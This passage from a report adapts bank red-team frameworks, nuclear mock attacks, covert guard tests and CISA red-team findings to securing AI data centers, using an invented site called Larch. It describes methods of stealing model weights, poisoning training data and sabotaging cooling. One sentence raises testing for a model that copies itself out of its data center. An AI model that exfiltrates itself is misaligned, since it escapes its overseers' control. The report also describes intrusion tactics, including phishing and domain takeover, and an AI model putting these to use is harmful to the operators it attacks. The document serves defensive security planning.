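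Real attackers may spend months on such research, and the law doesn't constrain them. The ECB and the Bank of England therefore have the bank being tested give the testers some information, such as an overview of the systems in scope and details of recent attacks. The ECB allows the bank to share information only if an advanced attacker with more time and no legal limits could have found it.

The control group then selects at least three scenarios. Under DORA, all but one must be based on known threats. The ECB calls the exception "scenario-X" and allows it to include methods not yet seen in use. An AI company could use scenario-X to test for a model that tries to copy itself out of the data center, since there is little evidence of this danger from real sites.

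Larch uses three conventional scenarios. In the first, a state-backed group tries to steal the model weights through a researcher's account. In the second, a disloyal contractor tampers with training data. In the third, saboteurs reach the cooling system by posing as members of a supplier's maintenance crew. The Bank of England wants insiders and suppliers to be at least considered in every CBEST test. To simulate an insider convincingly, it suggests testers use a real employee's profile and a working company device.

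A company that copied CBEST exactly might leave out the third scenario, since the Bank of England gives physical attacks as an example of something that may fall outside a test. TIBER-EU is more useful here because it lets testers break physical security to get onto the network or plant a device, as long as the bank formally consents and the testers stay within the law. But even then, the building is only a way to reach the computers. Neither program was designed for an attacker who wants to damage the building's equipment, the threat that worried Harris and Harris most.

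### Who the testers are

A DORA test needs at least three outside testers, including a manager with five years' experience of penetration and red-team testing and two others with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must provide five references. The threat-intelligence team can be smaller, with a manager who has five years' experience and a colleague who has two. This team needs three earlier assignments and three references. Both firms need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

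If a bank can't find people who meet all these requirements, the European Commission lets it hire others, provided it takes and records steps to limit the extra risk. A bank may also use its own employees if the authority approves and they have worked there for at least a year, but it must use outside testers for every third test. The ECB does not let the largest banks use their own staff.

CBEST relies more on accreditation and exams than on years of experience. The Bank of England accredits the firms, and the industry body CREST examines the individuals who sign off on the work. In its latest review of results, the Bank strongly encourages banks to change testers between tests, because different firms use different methods.

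The minimum test under DORA is small compared with the attacks an AI company has to worry about. Three testers working for twelve weeks is about eight person-months, whereas even RAND's OC3 operation has ten people working for several months. The European Commission's list of required skills includes writing exploits, physical entry and deceiving staff, but not chips, firmware or cooling systems.

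Larch has seven testers: a manager, two network specialists, one person who knows AI clusters, one who knows industrial controls, and two who specialize in getting into buildings. Two analysts from another company write the threat-intelligence report. Seven people working for 14 weeks do about 23 person-months of work, which is closer to OC3 but probably still below it.

### Fourteen weeks on live systems

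The testers first write a plan with the expected route to each flag, the methods they may and may not use, and the help they might need. It covers getting in, moving through the network and getting out. The ECB expects them to improvise when they hit an obstacle, as a real attacker would, but the control group and the test manager must approve changes to the plan.

The red team attacks the bank's live systems because a copy might not have the same forgotten accounts, and nobody would be defending it as usual. At least once a week, the team tells the control group and the test manager what it has done and what it will do next. The ECB recommends daily contact at critical moments.

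If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about a system. Otherwise, they could spend the whole test on a strong outer defense and never examine the inner ones. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag or switch off a security control. The final report must list every leg-up, because reaching the model weights shows much less about the defenses if someone gave the testers a password. It is less clear how far such help can stand in for the skills of a state attacker.

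Catching the testers doesn't end the test either. The control group can propose a way to continue in secret, perhaps by telling one analyst about the test. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together for a while. One way to do this is "catch-and-release", where the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on. Time spent working together still counts toward DORA's 12 weeks, so a reader of the final report should check how much of the attack was covert.

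Larch's testers spend four weeks trying to trick researchers into giving up their passwords, without success. The control group then gives them an ordinary researcher's account, as the plan allows. In the seventh week they reach the weight store and start copying the dummy file. An analyst notices six days later and cuts the connection, after the testers have copied about a quarter of the file.

Meanwhile, the tester playing a disloyal contractor adds the marked record to the test dataset, and nobody notices. The two entry specialists follow a maintenance crew into the plant room and photograph the tag. A guard stops them on their way out, after real saboteurs would have done the damage.

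### Rules for a site that cannot stop

The rules of engagement have to keep the testers from causing an outage. If an hour on each of Larch's 50,000 chips is worth $3, an outage costs $150,000 an hour in idle chips alone, and the company also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. The rules must also cover the defenders, or blue team, who could do just as much harm by disconnecting half the cluster to remove an intruder. The European Commission lists actions by the blue team among the risks a bank has to assess.

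DORA forbids the testers to do any of the following:

- destroy equipment without permission
- change data or systems in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupt critical functions
- attack systems outside the agreed scope
- disclose results without permission

The ECB's list also includes blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. The Bank of England lets testers reach a position from which they could carry out a destructive attack, but they must stop there. It accepts that this is less informative than a full test. At Larch, the head of facilities believes a shutdown command from the plant room would have worked. That may be wrong, and the company can't test it on a running hall.

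The control group at a bank can halt the test at any time. At Larch, any tester or member of the control group can do so by calling a number that someone answers day and night. They must call if:

- a training job slows or a temperature rises without explanation
- the defenders are about to cut power or disconnect part of the cluster
- anyone risks injury, or a guard reaches for a weapon
- the testers come across real weights or customer data
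- there are signs of a genuine intruder

The last condition matters because a secret test is good cover for a real attack. If the control group assumes that every alarm comes from its own testers, it could let a real thief through. Larch's testers therefore log each action and its time, and the control group checks every alarm against the log before it calls off the response.

RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal model weights, so the ban on them leaves a gap in the test. Giving a tester an insider's account fills part of that gap, because the test can then measure how much harm a bribed engineer could do, though not how easy it would be to bribe one. Most companies should accept that limit, because an employer that secretly offered its staff bribes would lose much of their trust and make them less willing to report suspicious approaches.

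A bank's attack plan must also set ethical limits on how testers may deceive people, and protect the privacy of those involved. Larch's testers can't pose as doctors or police, or invent a family emergency. They go unarmed and identify themselves as soon as a guard insists. Reports leave out the names of anyone the testers fooled, because a guard who expects to lose his job over a mistake may hide it.

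Attackers could use the findings, so the ECB wants banks to control who receives the reports, how long they keep them and how they destroy them. The Bank of England has banks remove names, network addresses and other technical details before it sees a report. If the testers find a critical flaw partway through, the bank can fix it at once. In CBEST, the testers may act as if a flaw reported by the threat-intelligence firm were still there after the bank fixes it, so that the repair doesn't spoil the rest of the test.

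After the test, the testers remove their tools and delete any passwords they collected. Backups need special attention because one made during the test may contain the testers' software, and restoring it months later would bring that software back. An AI site that saves its work every few hours could have hundreds of such copies.

American organizations can also use NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. Its control CA-8 covers penetration testing, and two of its enhancements fit a test like Larch. CA-8(2) calls for red-team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational systems" under "applicable rules of engagement". CA-8(3) calls for testing the building through "attempts to bypass or circumvent controls associated with physical access points to the facility". The organization decides how often to test its building and whether to announce the tests,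 so a company could claim to follow CA-8(3) even if it warns its guards every time.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

Testers also need permission from everyone with authority over the target. Iowa's State Court Administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test the physical and network security of the state's courts. The work included five court buildings around Des Moines, according to Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*. On September 11, 2019, local officers arrested two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, at the Dallas County Courthouse. They faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and bail was set at $100,000, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) and Business Record.

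The men had written authorization. Their rules of engagement expressly allowed physical attacks, including picking locks, as long as they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. But the Iowa Judicial Branch then said that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The client had approved a document that allowed more than it realized. Also, the state had hired the testers, but the county's sheriff was protecting the courthouse.

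DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing and dropped them on January 30, 2020. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) credited the sheriff with trying to protect the public. The two men later sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the case ended in a $600,000 settlement. Wynn said the affair had made nobody safer and sent a "chilling message" to security professionals.

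The settlement vindicated the testers, but it gives the next team little protection because it is not a ruling on who can authorize a break-in. An AI data center can involve even more parties than a county courthouse. A tenant can't authorize testers to pick the landlord's locks or enter another tenant's rooms, and a power company may own some of the equipment inside the fence.

A CBEST test can't begin until the bank confirms that the right contracts are in place. The testers also need permission for every system they attack, because without it they could break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Larch's lawyer gets signatures from the owners of the land and the building and from the guard company. She puts the power company's equipment off limits. She also has the executive initial each physical method, including lockpicking, so that nobody can later claim they didn't know about it.

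Each tester carries a letter with two phone numbers. The lawyer also tells one senior local police officer about the test, because an officer who arrives at night and finds strangers with lockpicks is a danger to everyone there. The lawyer tells only one because every extra person who knows might give the test away. The senior officer agrees to keep it secret and to be reachable on the nights when the testers plan to go in.

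### Replay, reports and repairs

When the attack ends, the control group tells the defenders that it was a test. Under DORA, the testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached, which routes worked or failed and what help they received. The defenders write their own report that matches each step of the attack with what they detected and the log entries behind it. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams replay the test together and hold a purple-team exercise on the problems they want to investigate further.

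The defenders probably learn most from the replay. Larch's analysts find that the outgoing file had triggered an alert on the first day, but it was one of several hundred and nobody opened it. In the purple-team exercise, they change the alert and the testers send the file again. This time an analyst stops it within 20 minutes. That is an improvement, but the analyst knew what was coming, and only another unannounced attempt could show whether the analysts would stop the file on an ordinary night.

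The bank then writes a summary and a repair plan. For every finding, the plan must give the cause, the remedy, the people responsible, an expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The cause deserves the most thought. At Larch, anyone with a contractor's account could edit the test dataset. The underlying cause is that nobody reviews changes to training data, and other people could still exploit that if the company removed only that one contractor's access. Whether anyone outside checks that the repairs happen depends on who required the test.

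Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England treats a test as pass-or-fail, and the ECB calls its tests snapshots. Larch's results show why that caution is reasonable. One analyst caught one transfer after six days, and on another shift the transfer might have run for all 23 days. The company now has solid evidence that thieves can reach its weight store from an ordinary researcher's account, but much weaker evidence that its staff would catch them.

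### What CBEST tests have found

Each year, British regulators publish anonymized lessons from recent tests. According to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), they do this so that the whole financial sector can benefit, including firms that have not been tested. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their own sites.

The latest review, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 tests. Between them the testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. The regulators did not publish the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also didn't report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, but they sorted the most significant ones into five areas:

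| Area | What testers exploited |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and data | Unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, and weak encryption of stored data |
| Identity and access | Weak passwords, passwords stored as plain text, and accounts with more access than they needed |
| Detection and response | Poorly tuned alerts, and traffic that nobody inspected |
| Networks | Too little separation between important systems, or between development and live systems |
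| Staff | People who fell for phishing, kept passwords in spreadsheets, or worked at help desks that barely checked who was calling |

None of this is exotic, although the attackers that testers most often imitated included highly capable states, organized criminals and malicious insiders. Testers take the easiest route they can find, so a review of their successes will mostly describe easy routes and contain very little evidence about whether harder attacks would have worked. Such a review therefore doesn't show that banks would be safe from states if they fixed their passwords.

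Tests keep finding the same kinds of weakness. In the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023), the regulators "again" stressed basic security practices, and two years later they were still reporting gaps in the foundations. This suggests that large, closely supervised companies still struggle with the basics after a decade of testing and public advice. Banks aren't necessarily ignoring their results, since the regulators may test different firms each year and the published reviews don't follow any one firm over time.

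The banks also scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average they exceeded their targets in every area. A company can apparently do this well and still make basic security mistakes, such as keeping passwords in a spreadsheet.

An AI company should expect much the same findings from its first test. The missing barrier between development and live systems is a particular worry, because researchers at a training site need to move code and data quickly between their own machines and the cluster. Finding an unpatched server or a password in a shared folder doesn't take seven specialists and a year, so Larch's owner should look for those with cheap scans before week 1 and save the 14 weeks of attack for the weight store, the training data and the plant room.

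## What have physical tests of guarded sites shown?

Bank testers usually enter a building only to reach its computers, so an AI company can learn little about its guards and fences from their results. Better evidence comes from American nuclear sites, where mock attackers have fought the guards for decades, and from government buildings, where investigators carry forbidden items past guards who don't know about the test.

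### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock armed attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, on commercial nuclear plants since 1991. Before September 2001, each plant had one about every eight years. The law now requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's guards at least every three years.

The exercises test a plant against the "design-basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. The mock attackers try to reach a "target set" and pretend to destroy it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

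AI data centers appear to have no official design-basis threat, so a company that wants one has to write its own, perhaps based on RAND's attacker levels. It should also work out its target sets, the combinations of equipment that would stop the site if they failed together. Harris and Harris were worried about a target set with only one component.

Preparation takes weeks, according to a February 2026 background paper by NRC staff. Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, touring the site and talking through possible attacks. They write the scenarios with help from active-duty special operations troops, then hand them to the mock attackers, who plan and rehearse the details. The plant's owner receives the finished plan to organize the exercise and has two weeks (three from 2027) to object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat. The inspectors then return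 for a week of exercises.

In mock attacks on nuclear plants, both sides fire blanks and use laser equipment that simulates gunfire. A separate shift of guards keeps protecting the plant during the exercise. Energy Digital's *Nuclear Plant War Games Highlight Security Risks* reports that the owner announces the attack so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. This precaution is sensible because the real guards carry loaded weapons, but it makes the defenders unusually alert.

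The nuclear industry also supplies the mock attackers. Its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one of the two teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC and its special operations advisers monitor both teams for conflicts of interest. An AI company that asked its guard contractor to pick the testers would create the same conflict, and no regulator would be monitoring it.

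### Two failures in 33 exercises

The NRC gives each exercise one of four scores. The counts for 2025 come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

| Score | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" all of it | 2 |
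| Indeterminate | Something skewed the exercise so badly that nobody could judge it | 0 |

These exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants and one at a facility that handles highly enriched uranium. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding stopped three more exercises. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year, for a total of eight.

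Nuclear plants used to fail mock attacks much more often. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year and credits the plants with a significant improvement. The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. The NRC assumed a larger attacking force after 2001, which makes the exercise harder, but it no longer provides the attackers itself.

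NRC staff wrote in February that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily find by reading a plant's security plans. After watching some exercises, for example, the staff advised owners on how guards should move and identify targets so they don't shoot each other.

All eight ineffective exercises led to "Green" findings, the NRC's lowest grade, meaning very low security significance. Someone who read only the grades would not learn that mock attackers had disabled enough equipment to damage a reactor core. An AI company's board should therefore ask what the testers reached as well as how the company graded the finding.

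### The NRC hands over the exercises

On April 3, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the exercises after 2028. Plant owners will then run their own, and the NRC will observe one at each plant in every inspection cycle. The NRC's staff had instead recommended keeping two exercises and giving owners a bigger part in planning them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will also stop scoring exercises as effective or ineffective, and will cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

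The NRC argues in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that it can meet the same goals with about half the resources. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the scores had encouraged both sides to care about winning rather than learning. He also expected the attacks to become more realistic, because owners know their plants better than the NRC does. The NRC will still choose the target.

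Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* (Habertürk). The NRC replied that dropping pass-or-fail scores would greatly reduce any concern about conflicts of interest.

That reply is only partly convincing. An owner has a reason to prefer an easy exercise even if nobody scores it, because weaknesses cost money to fix. Bank tests in Europe and Britain aren't pass-or-fail either, but the authorities still require outside testers for at least some of them. The NRC is giving up scoring and control of the attack at the same time. The public will also lose the yearly count of failures, which is the main evidence that plants have improved.

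Further changes may follow. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules, which chairman Ho Nieh said would replace ones that reflected past threats and technologies (NRC (2026)). The proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would:

- remove the minimum of ten armed responders per plant
- let owners rely on police or other responders from outside, with the commissioners' approval if a plant has no responders of its own
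- cut tactical drills from four a year to two
- require each guard to join a full exercise every three years instead of every year

In July the NRC gave the public more time to comment (NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026)). There appears to be no final rule yet.

The proposal would also let owners define failure differently, by how much radiation reaches the public. Lyman objects that attackers could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC sees the change as a way to cover new reactors that may not have a conventional core. An AI company faces a similar choice about whether to count leaked research secrets as a failure, or only stolen weights.

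### Three protesters at a weapons site

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, not the NRC, oversees the site and planned to spend about $150 million on its security in 2012. Early on July 28 that year, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that one of them was an 82-year-old nun. The protesters defaced the building and beat its wall with a hammer.

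*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that the guards knew almost immediately that several alarms had gone off, but that nearly everything after that went wrong. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another didn't notice the protesters on a camera screen. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months.

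Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. They told investigators that workers often turned up at night without warning, although site officials said there was a process for approving such work. The first officer to reach the protesters stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call and noticed them only when they walked up to surrender. He then let them wander and take things out of their backpacks.

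Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better-performing sites in the weapons complex, and its guards and security systems received high ratings. Those ratings relied on contractors' reports, which were based on self-assessments. A federal review in May 2012 found that Y-12 was very likely to detect intruders. The review examined only the alarm system and was probably right about it, but the site still failed when intruders broke in.

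Staff checks of cameras and other devices had a similar flaw. They confirmed that a signal was coming through but not that every feature worked. One broken feature would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone, had it been working, and nobody knew how long it had been out of order. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

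### Guards who saw the test in advance

In an earlier test, on June 26, 2003, Y-12 held a mock attack to gather realistic data for its security plan. Shortly before it began, two guards saw computer simulations of the four attacks they were about to face, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The inspector general concluded that the leak might have compromised the results.

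Investigators also heard about improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s. Guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would choose, what their target was and whether they would create a diversion, according to POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 is Nothing New*. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that guards also put up barricades before a test and departed from their normal response plan during it. A site that used such results to decide how many guards it needed could easily have hired too few.

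POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* cites unnamed government sources who said that the guards had failed another mock attack. Outsiders can't check that account, but it suggests that Y-12's high ratings left out some of what people knew about the site.

The problem recurred a month after the 2012 break-in, when federal inspectors came to examine the guards. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy of it in a guard's patrol vehicle. The answers had also leaked, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012).

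The inspectors had emailed the encrypted test to the company that ran the site and asked it to check the questions. That company forwarded the test to the guard company, and by the next day a supervisor was sending it to shift captains as a study aid. The guard company's staff denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but found the denial hard to believe.

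The contractor reviewed a test of its own performance partly because federal officials at many sites didn't know enough about guard work to check the questions themselves. Larch, the invented AI site, has a similar weakness because its control group includes the guards' supervisor, who doesn't need to know which door the testers will use.

### Unannounced tests at the front door

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tests guards without warning. For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators tried to carry a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 federal buildings. The guards, whose job was to screen visitors for such items, found the item in 14 of 27 tests.

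The GAO chose the buildings for variety, so the result doesn't show how guards perform nationwide. Even if the sample had been random, with only 27 tests the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds. But the Federal Protective Service, which oversees these guards, also ran covert tests from 2020 to 2023. The GAO analyzed 488 of them and found that guards also missed the item about half the time. In an earlier set of tests, reported in 2010, guards caught 18 of 53.

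Security did even worse in the GAO's next round of tests, when investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs and staff didn't detect it at any of them (GAO, *Facility Security*, 2026). Only two of the facilities had metal detectors. One wasn't in use, and officers did nothing when the other went off, according to Government Executive (2026). Investigators also got into nonpublic areas, such as offices and treatment rooms, at 8 of the 16 facilities where they tried.

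Hospitals want to be welcoming, and most of these had no equipment for finding a hidden weapon, so their result is weak evidence about a site with a fence and a staffed gate. The ignored metal detector is more worrying for other sites because, as at Y-12, a machine detected something and the people in charge of it didn't act.

Nuclear guards protected their target sets in 30 of 33 announced exercises, while guards at federal buildings missed about half the items in unannounced tests. Much of that gap comes from differences in training, pay and task. But an AI company still needs both kinds of test, because announced exercises mostly show what guards can do at their best, and it takes an unannounced test to show what they do on an ordinary day.

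The Federal Protective Service also learned less from its tests than it could have. Officials recorded the cause as "human factor" in more than 80% of the cases that the GAO reviewed, though in several of them their own notes described a more specific problem, such as faulty equipment or a badly done second search. A manager can fix a faulty scanner or retrain guards to search bags, but can't do much with a cause recorded only as "human factor". In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402–0 for a bill that would require the agency to analyze its covert tests consistently and make guard companies retrain anyone who fails, according to Government Executive (2025).

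### Calculating whether the guards arrive in time

Security engineers combine the results of such tests using a standard formula. For a given route into a site, the effectiveness of its security is the probability of interrupting the attackers multiplied by the probability of then stopping them.

To interrupt the attackers, responders must arrive before they finish. Detection therefore counts only if the attackers still need more time than the responders take to get there. Suppose that responders need 240 seconds and the attackers have to pass three layers of defense:

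| Layer | Chance of detection | Delay remaining | Does detection count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 600 seconds | Yes |
| Building door | 0.7 | 300 seconds | Yes |
| Equipment room | 0.9 | 60 seconds | No |

The attackers avoid interruption only if the first two layers both miss them. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, so the probability of interruption is 0.85. If the responders have a 0.8 chance of stopping attackers they reach in time, effectiveness is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, and roughly one attack in three would succeed.

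The best sensor in this example adds nothing to effectiveness, which would still be 0.68 even if it were replaced with a perfect one. If a stronger barrier after that sensor delayed the attackers by another 200 seconds, all three layers would count and effectiveness would rise to about 0.79. If the response slowed to 320 seconds, only the fence would count and effectiveness would fall to 0.40.

Y-12 shows how such a calculation can go wrong. An alarm counts as detection only if someone believes it. If guards in the example dismissed half of all alarms as false, effectiveness would drop from 0.68 to 0.41, even though the sensors worked as well as before.

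The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently. At Y-12, guards who expect night-time maintenance might dismiss both an alarm at the fence and a noise at the wall. In the example, if the door missed attackers only when the fence had missed them too, the probability of interruption would fall to 0.70 and effectiveness to 0.56.

For this calculation, covert tests give evidence about detection, timed drills measure response time, and mock attacks indicate whether responders can win. An announced mock attack is a poor guide to detection. The owner also needs a separate figure for each route into the site, and the lowest matters most because attackers can choose where to enter.

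The intruders' goal also affects how much time guards have to stop them. Saboteurs are finished once they damage the equipment, but thieves still have to get out. The guard who caught Larch's entry specialists on their way out might have recovered a stolen disk, but would have been too late to prevent damage to the cooling.

### What carries over to a data center

The calculation works best for people who force their way in. A contractor with a valid badge may set off no alarm, so the chance of detection could be near zero at every layer. For an AI data center, testing the ordinary ways of getting in is probably more urgent than staging a mock gun battle.

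Construction crews are an obvious place to start testing. In 2005 the inspector general found that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter Y-12 on several occasions (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General). An AI company building new halls beside working ones may have crews inside its fence for years. Testers can check whether someone with a plausible but false work order can get a badge, and whether a badge for the building site also opens a finished hall.

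A company must also decide when to begin strict vetting. The NRC has proposed applying its full access rules at new nuclear plants when workers start loading fuel into the reactor, instead of when the fuel arrives, because it believes the risk begins to rise only at loading. That reasoning doesn't suit a data center, where someone could hide a listening device in a wall or tamper with a cable months before the first chip arrives.

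Guards and escorts need to know what work to expect. Y-12's guards had no reliable way to tell an intruder with a hammer from a repair crew. In a data center where hardware fails every day, a stranger carrying a server looks ordinary. A tester posing as a technician could ask to work on a rack that isn't on the day's work list. An escort who has no list, or can't tell one rack from another, wouldn't notice that the work wasn't scheduled.

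Tests should cover both what enters a site and what leaves it. In 2007 the inspector general reported that half of the dog teams it watched at Energy Department sites failed to find explosives. A year later it found that staff might have improperly taken as many as 37 laptops into a restricted area at Y-12. Data centers send out broken drives, some of which may hold checkpoints. Testers could add a harmless drive with a hidden tag to an outgoing shipment to see whether anyone notices that it shouldn't be there.

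The GAO's method suits all of these because each attempt is short and cheap. A company would learn little from one attempt at one gate, but it could make dozens a year, on different shifts and at different entrances, and record the specific cause of each failure. Even a short test needs written permission from everyone with authority over the site, as the arrests of Coalfire's testers in Iowa showed.

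Y-12 also had separate contractors for its security equipment and its guards, and the inspector general thought this had led to conflicting priorities. A rented data center could easily have the same problem if the landlord maintains the cameras and the tenant hires the guards. Testers should find out who fixes a broken camera and who tells the guards about it in the meantime.

Other parts of the nuclear model fit data centers less well. A data center may have unarmed guards who call the police. If the police took 15 minutes to reach the site in the example, they would arrive too late at every layer and effectiveness would be zero, however good the alarms were. The owner would need much stronger barriers or a faster response. Armed guards are one option, but they put testers and staff in more danger and may be hard to justify where a break-in can't release radiation.

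Good guards also don't protect an AI site from attackers who reach its power or cooling controls over the network. In 2025, cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the NRC's 61 findings at power plants, while force-on-force inspections produced five. The NRC expects cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programs mature.

### Drones over the fence

In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. An ordinary entry test could not have shown whether those sites were ready for such an attack, because drones don't have to get past badge checks or escorts. There may be almost no delay between detecting a drone and its strike, and a company's guards have little chance of stopping it.

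The NRC ruled that nuclear plant owners need not defend against a terrorist attack by aircraft, because protection from airborne threats was the responsibility of the military and other federal bodies (C&EN's *Nuclear sites need not plan for air attack*). Its chairman at the time, Dale Klein, also argued that the plants were robust enough to withstand a crash. Lyman notes that the NRC has never required defenses against attack by jets or drones, and thinks military drones have made the threat worse.

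Leaving air defense to governments is reasonable, since few countries would let a cloud company shoot down aircraft. Klein's second argument is much weaker for data centers, which don't have a reactor's thick concrete. Data center owners can still test what happens after a strike. In a tabletop exercise, managers could suppose they have lost a whole site and work out which customers to move first, whether other sites have room for them, and how much of a training run survives in checkpoints stored elsewhere. They could then move some of the work in a live test.

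They should also rehearse security at the damaged site. After a strike, the doors may be open, the cameras may have no power, and firefighters and repair crews will need to get in quickly. A thief could pose as a firefighter or repair worker. Backup copies of the weights let a company recover elsewhere, but each copy also has to be guarded, so testers should try to steal the backups as well as the original.

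## What have government cyber red teams found in critical infrastructure?

The US government also uses red teams to test its own computer networks and those of organizations that provide water and other essential services. It has published a handful of the results, in far more detail than British regulators give about tests of banks. These reports trace the testers' steps from the first email to the last server and describe what the defenders were doing at the time.

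### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the American military held a no-notice exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997), a declassified message, a crisis team began working on it around the clock on June 9. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The red team aimed to damage civilian infrastructure and take control of the military's command systems. The scenario also included hostage seizures and commando raids.

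By later accounts, the hackers had no inside information and used only techniques and software that anyone could find on the internet, but they gained full control of more than 30 government networks. They broke into military networks but only simulated the attacks on power companies. These details need some caution because very little about the exercise is publicly known, according to the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental group that has posted declassified documents and an NSA video about it.

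The exercise informed the Marsh Report, an early federal study of how to protect critical infrastructure. The National Security Archive also credits it with leading directly to what became US Cyber Command. Few tests change an institution at all, but "directly" overstates this one's influence, because the Pentagon set up Cyber Command only in 2010, after a series of smaller units.

### Stopped by a login prompt and the calendar

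The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, runs red-team tests for companies that request them. CISA (2023) described a three-month test of a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The operator wanted to know whether attackers could reach two of its "sensitive business systems", CISA's term for the computers an organization most needs to protect.

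The testers searched more than three million of the operator's internet addresses and found no easy way in, so they emailed seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to virtual meetings. Two opened the malicious file that came with the invitation. A second round of emails, aimed at people with administrator rights on a badly configured server, gave the testers a lasting foothold.

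From that server, the testers took over the domain, the system that decides who may log in to which Windows computer. An attacker who controls a domain can log in as almost anyone. At one site, nobody had changed the password that protects the domain's login tickets for more than ten years, so anyone who copied it could have forged logins for years. The testers then used the operator's device-management software to take over workstations connected to the two target systems.

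The testers never reached either target system. One required a second proof of identity that they didn't have. They had a plausible plan for reaching the other, but the time allowed for the covert phase ran out. Only the first failure counts as a success for the defense, because a spy could have kept going past the deadline.

The operator noticed none of this. In the second phase, the testers set off 13 kinds of suspicious activity to see which would get a response, and 10 got none. In the other three cases, staff isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported fake ransomware. Nobody reacted when the testers sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. At an AI company, a gigabyte could hold a great deal of research code and notes.

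### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA can test federal agencies without their permission. In 2023, it tested a large civilian agency under a program called SILENTSHIELD (CISA, 2024). The testers spent five months imitating a foreign state's hackers and then three months helping the defenders improve.

The testers first entered through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had not patched. They promptly told their contacts at the agency, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. Through this route, the testers fully compromised one group of Unix servers but could not get into the agency's Windows network.

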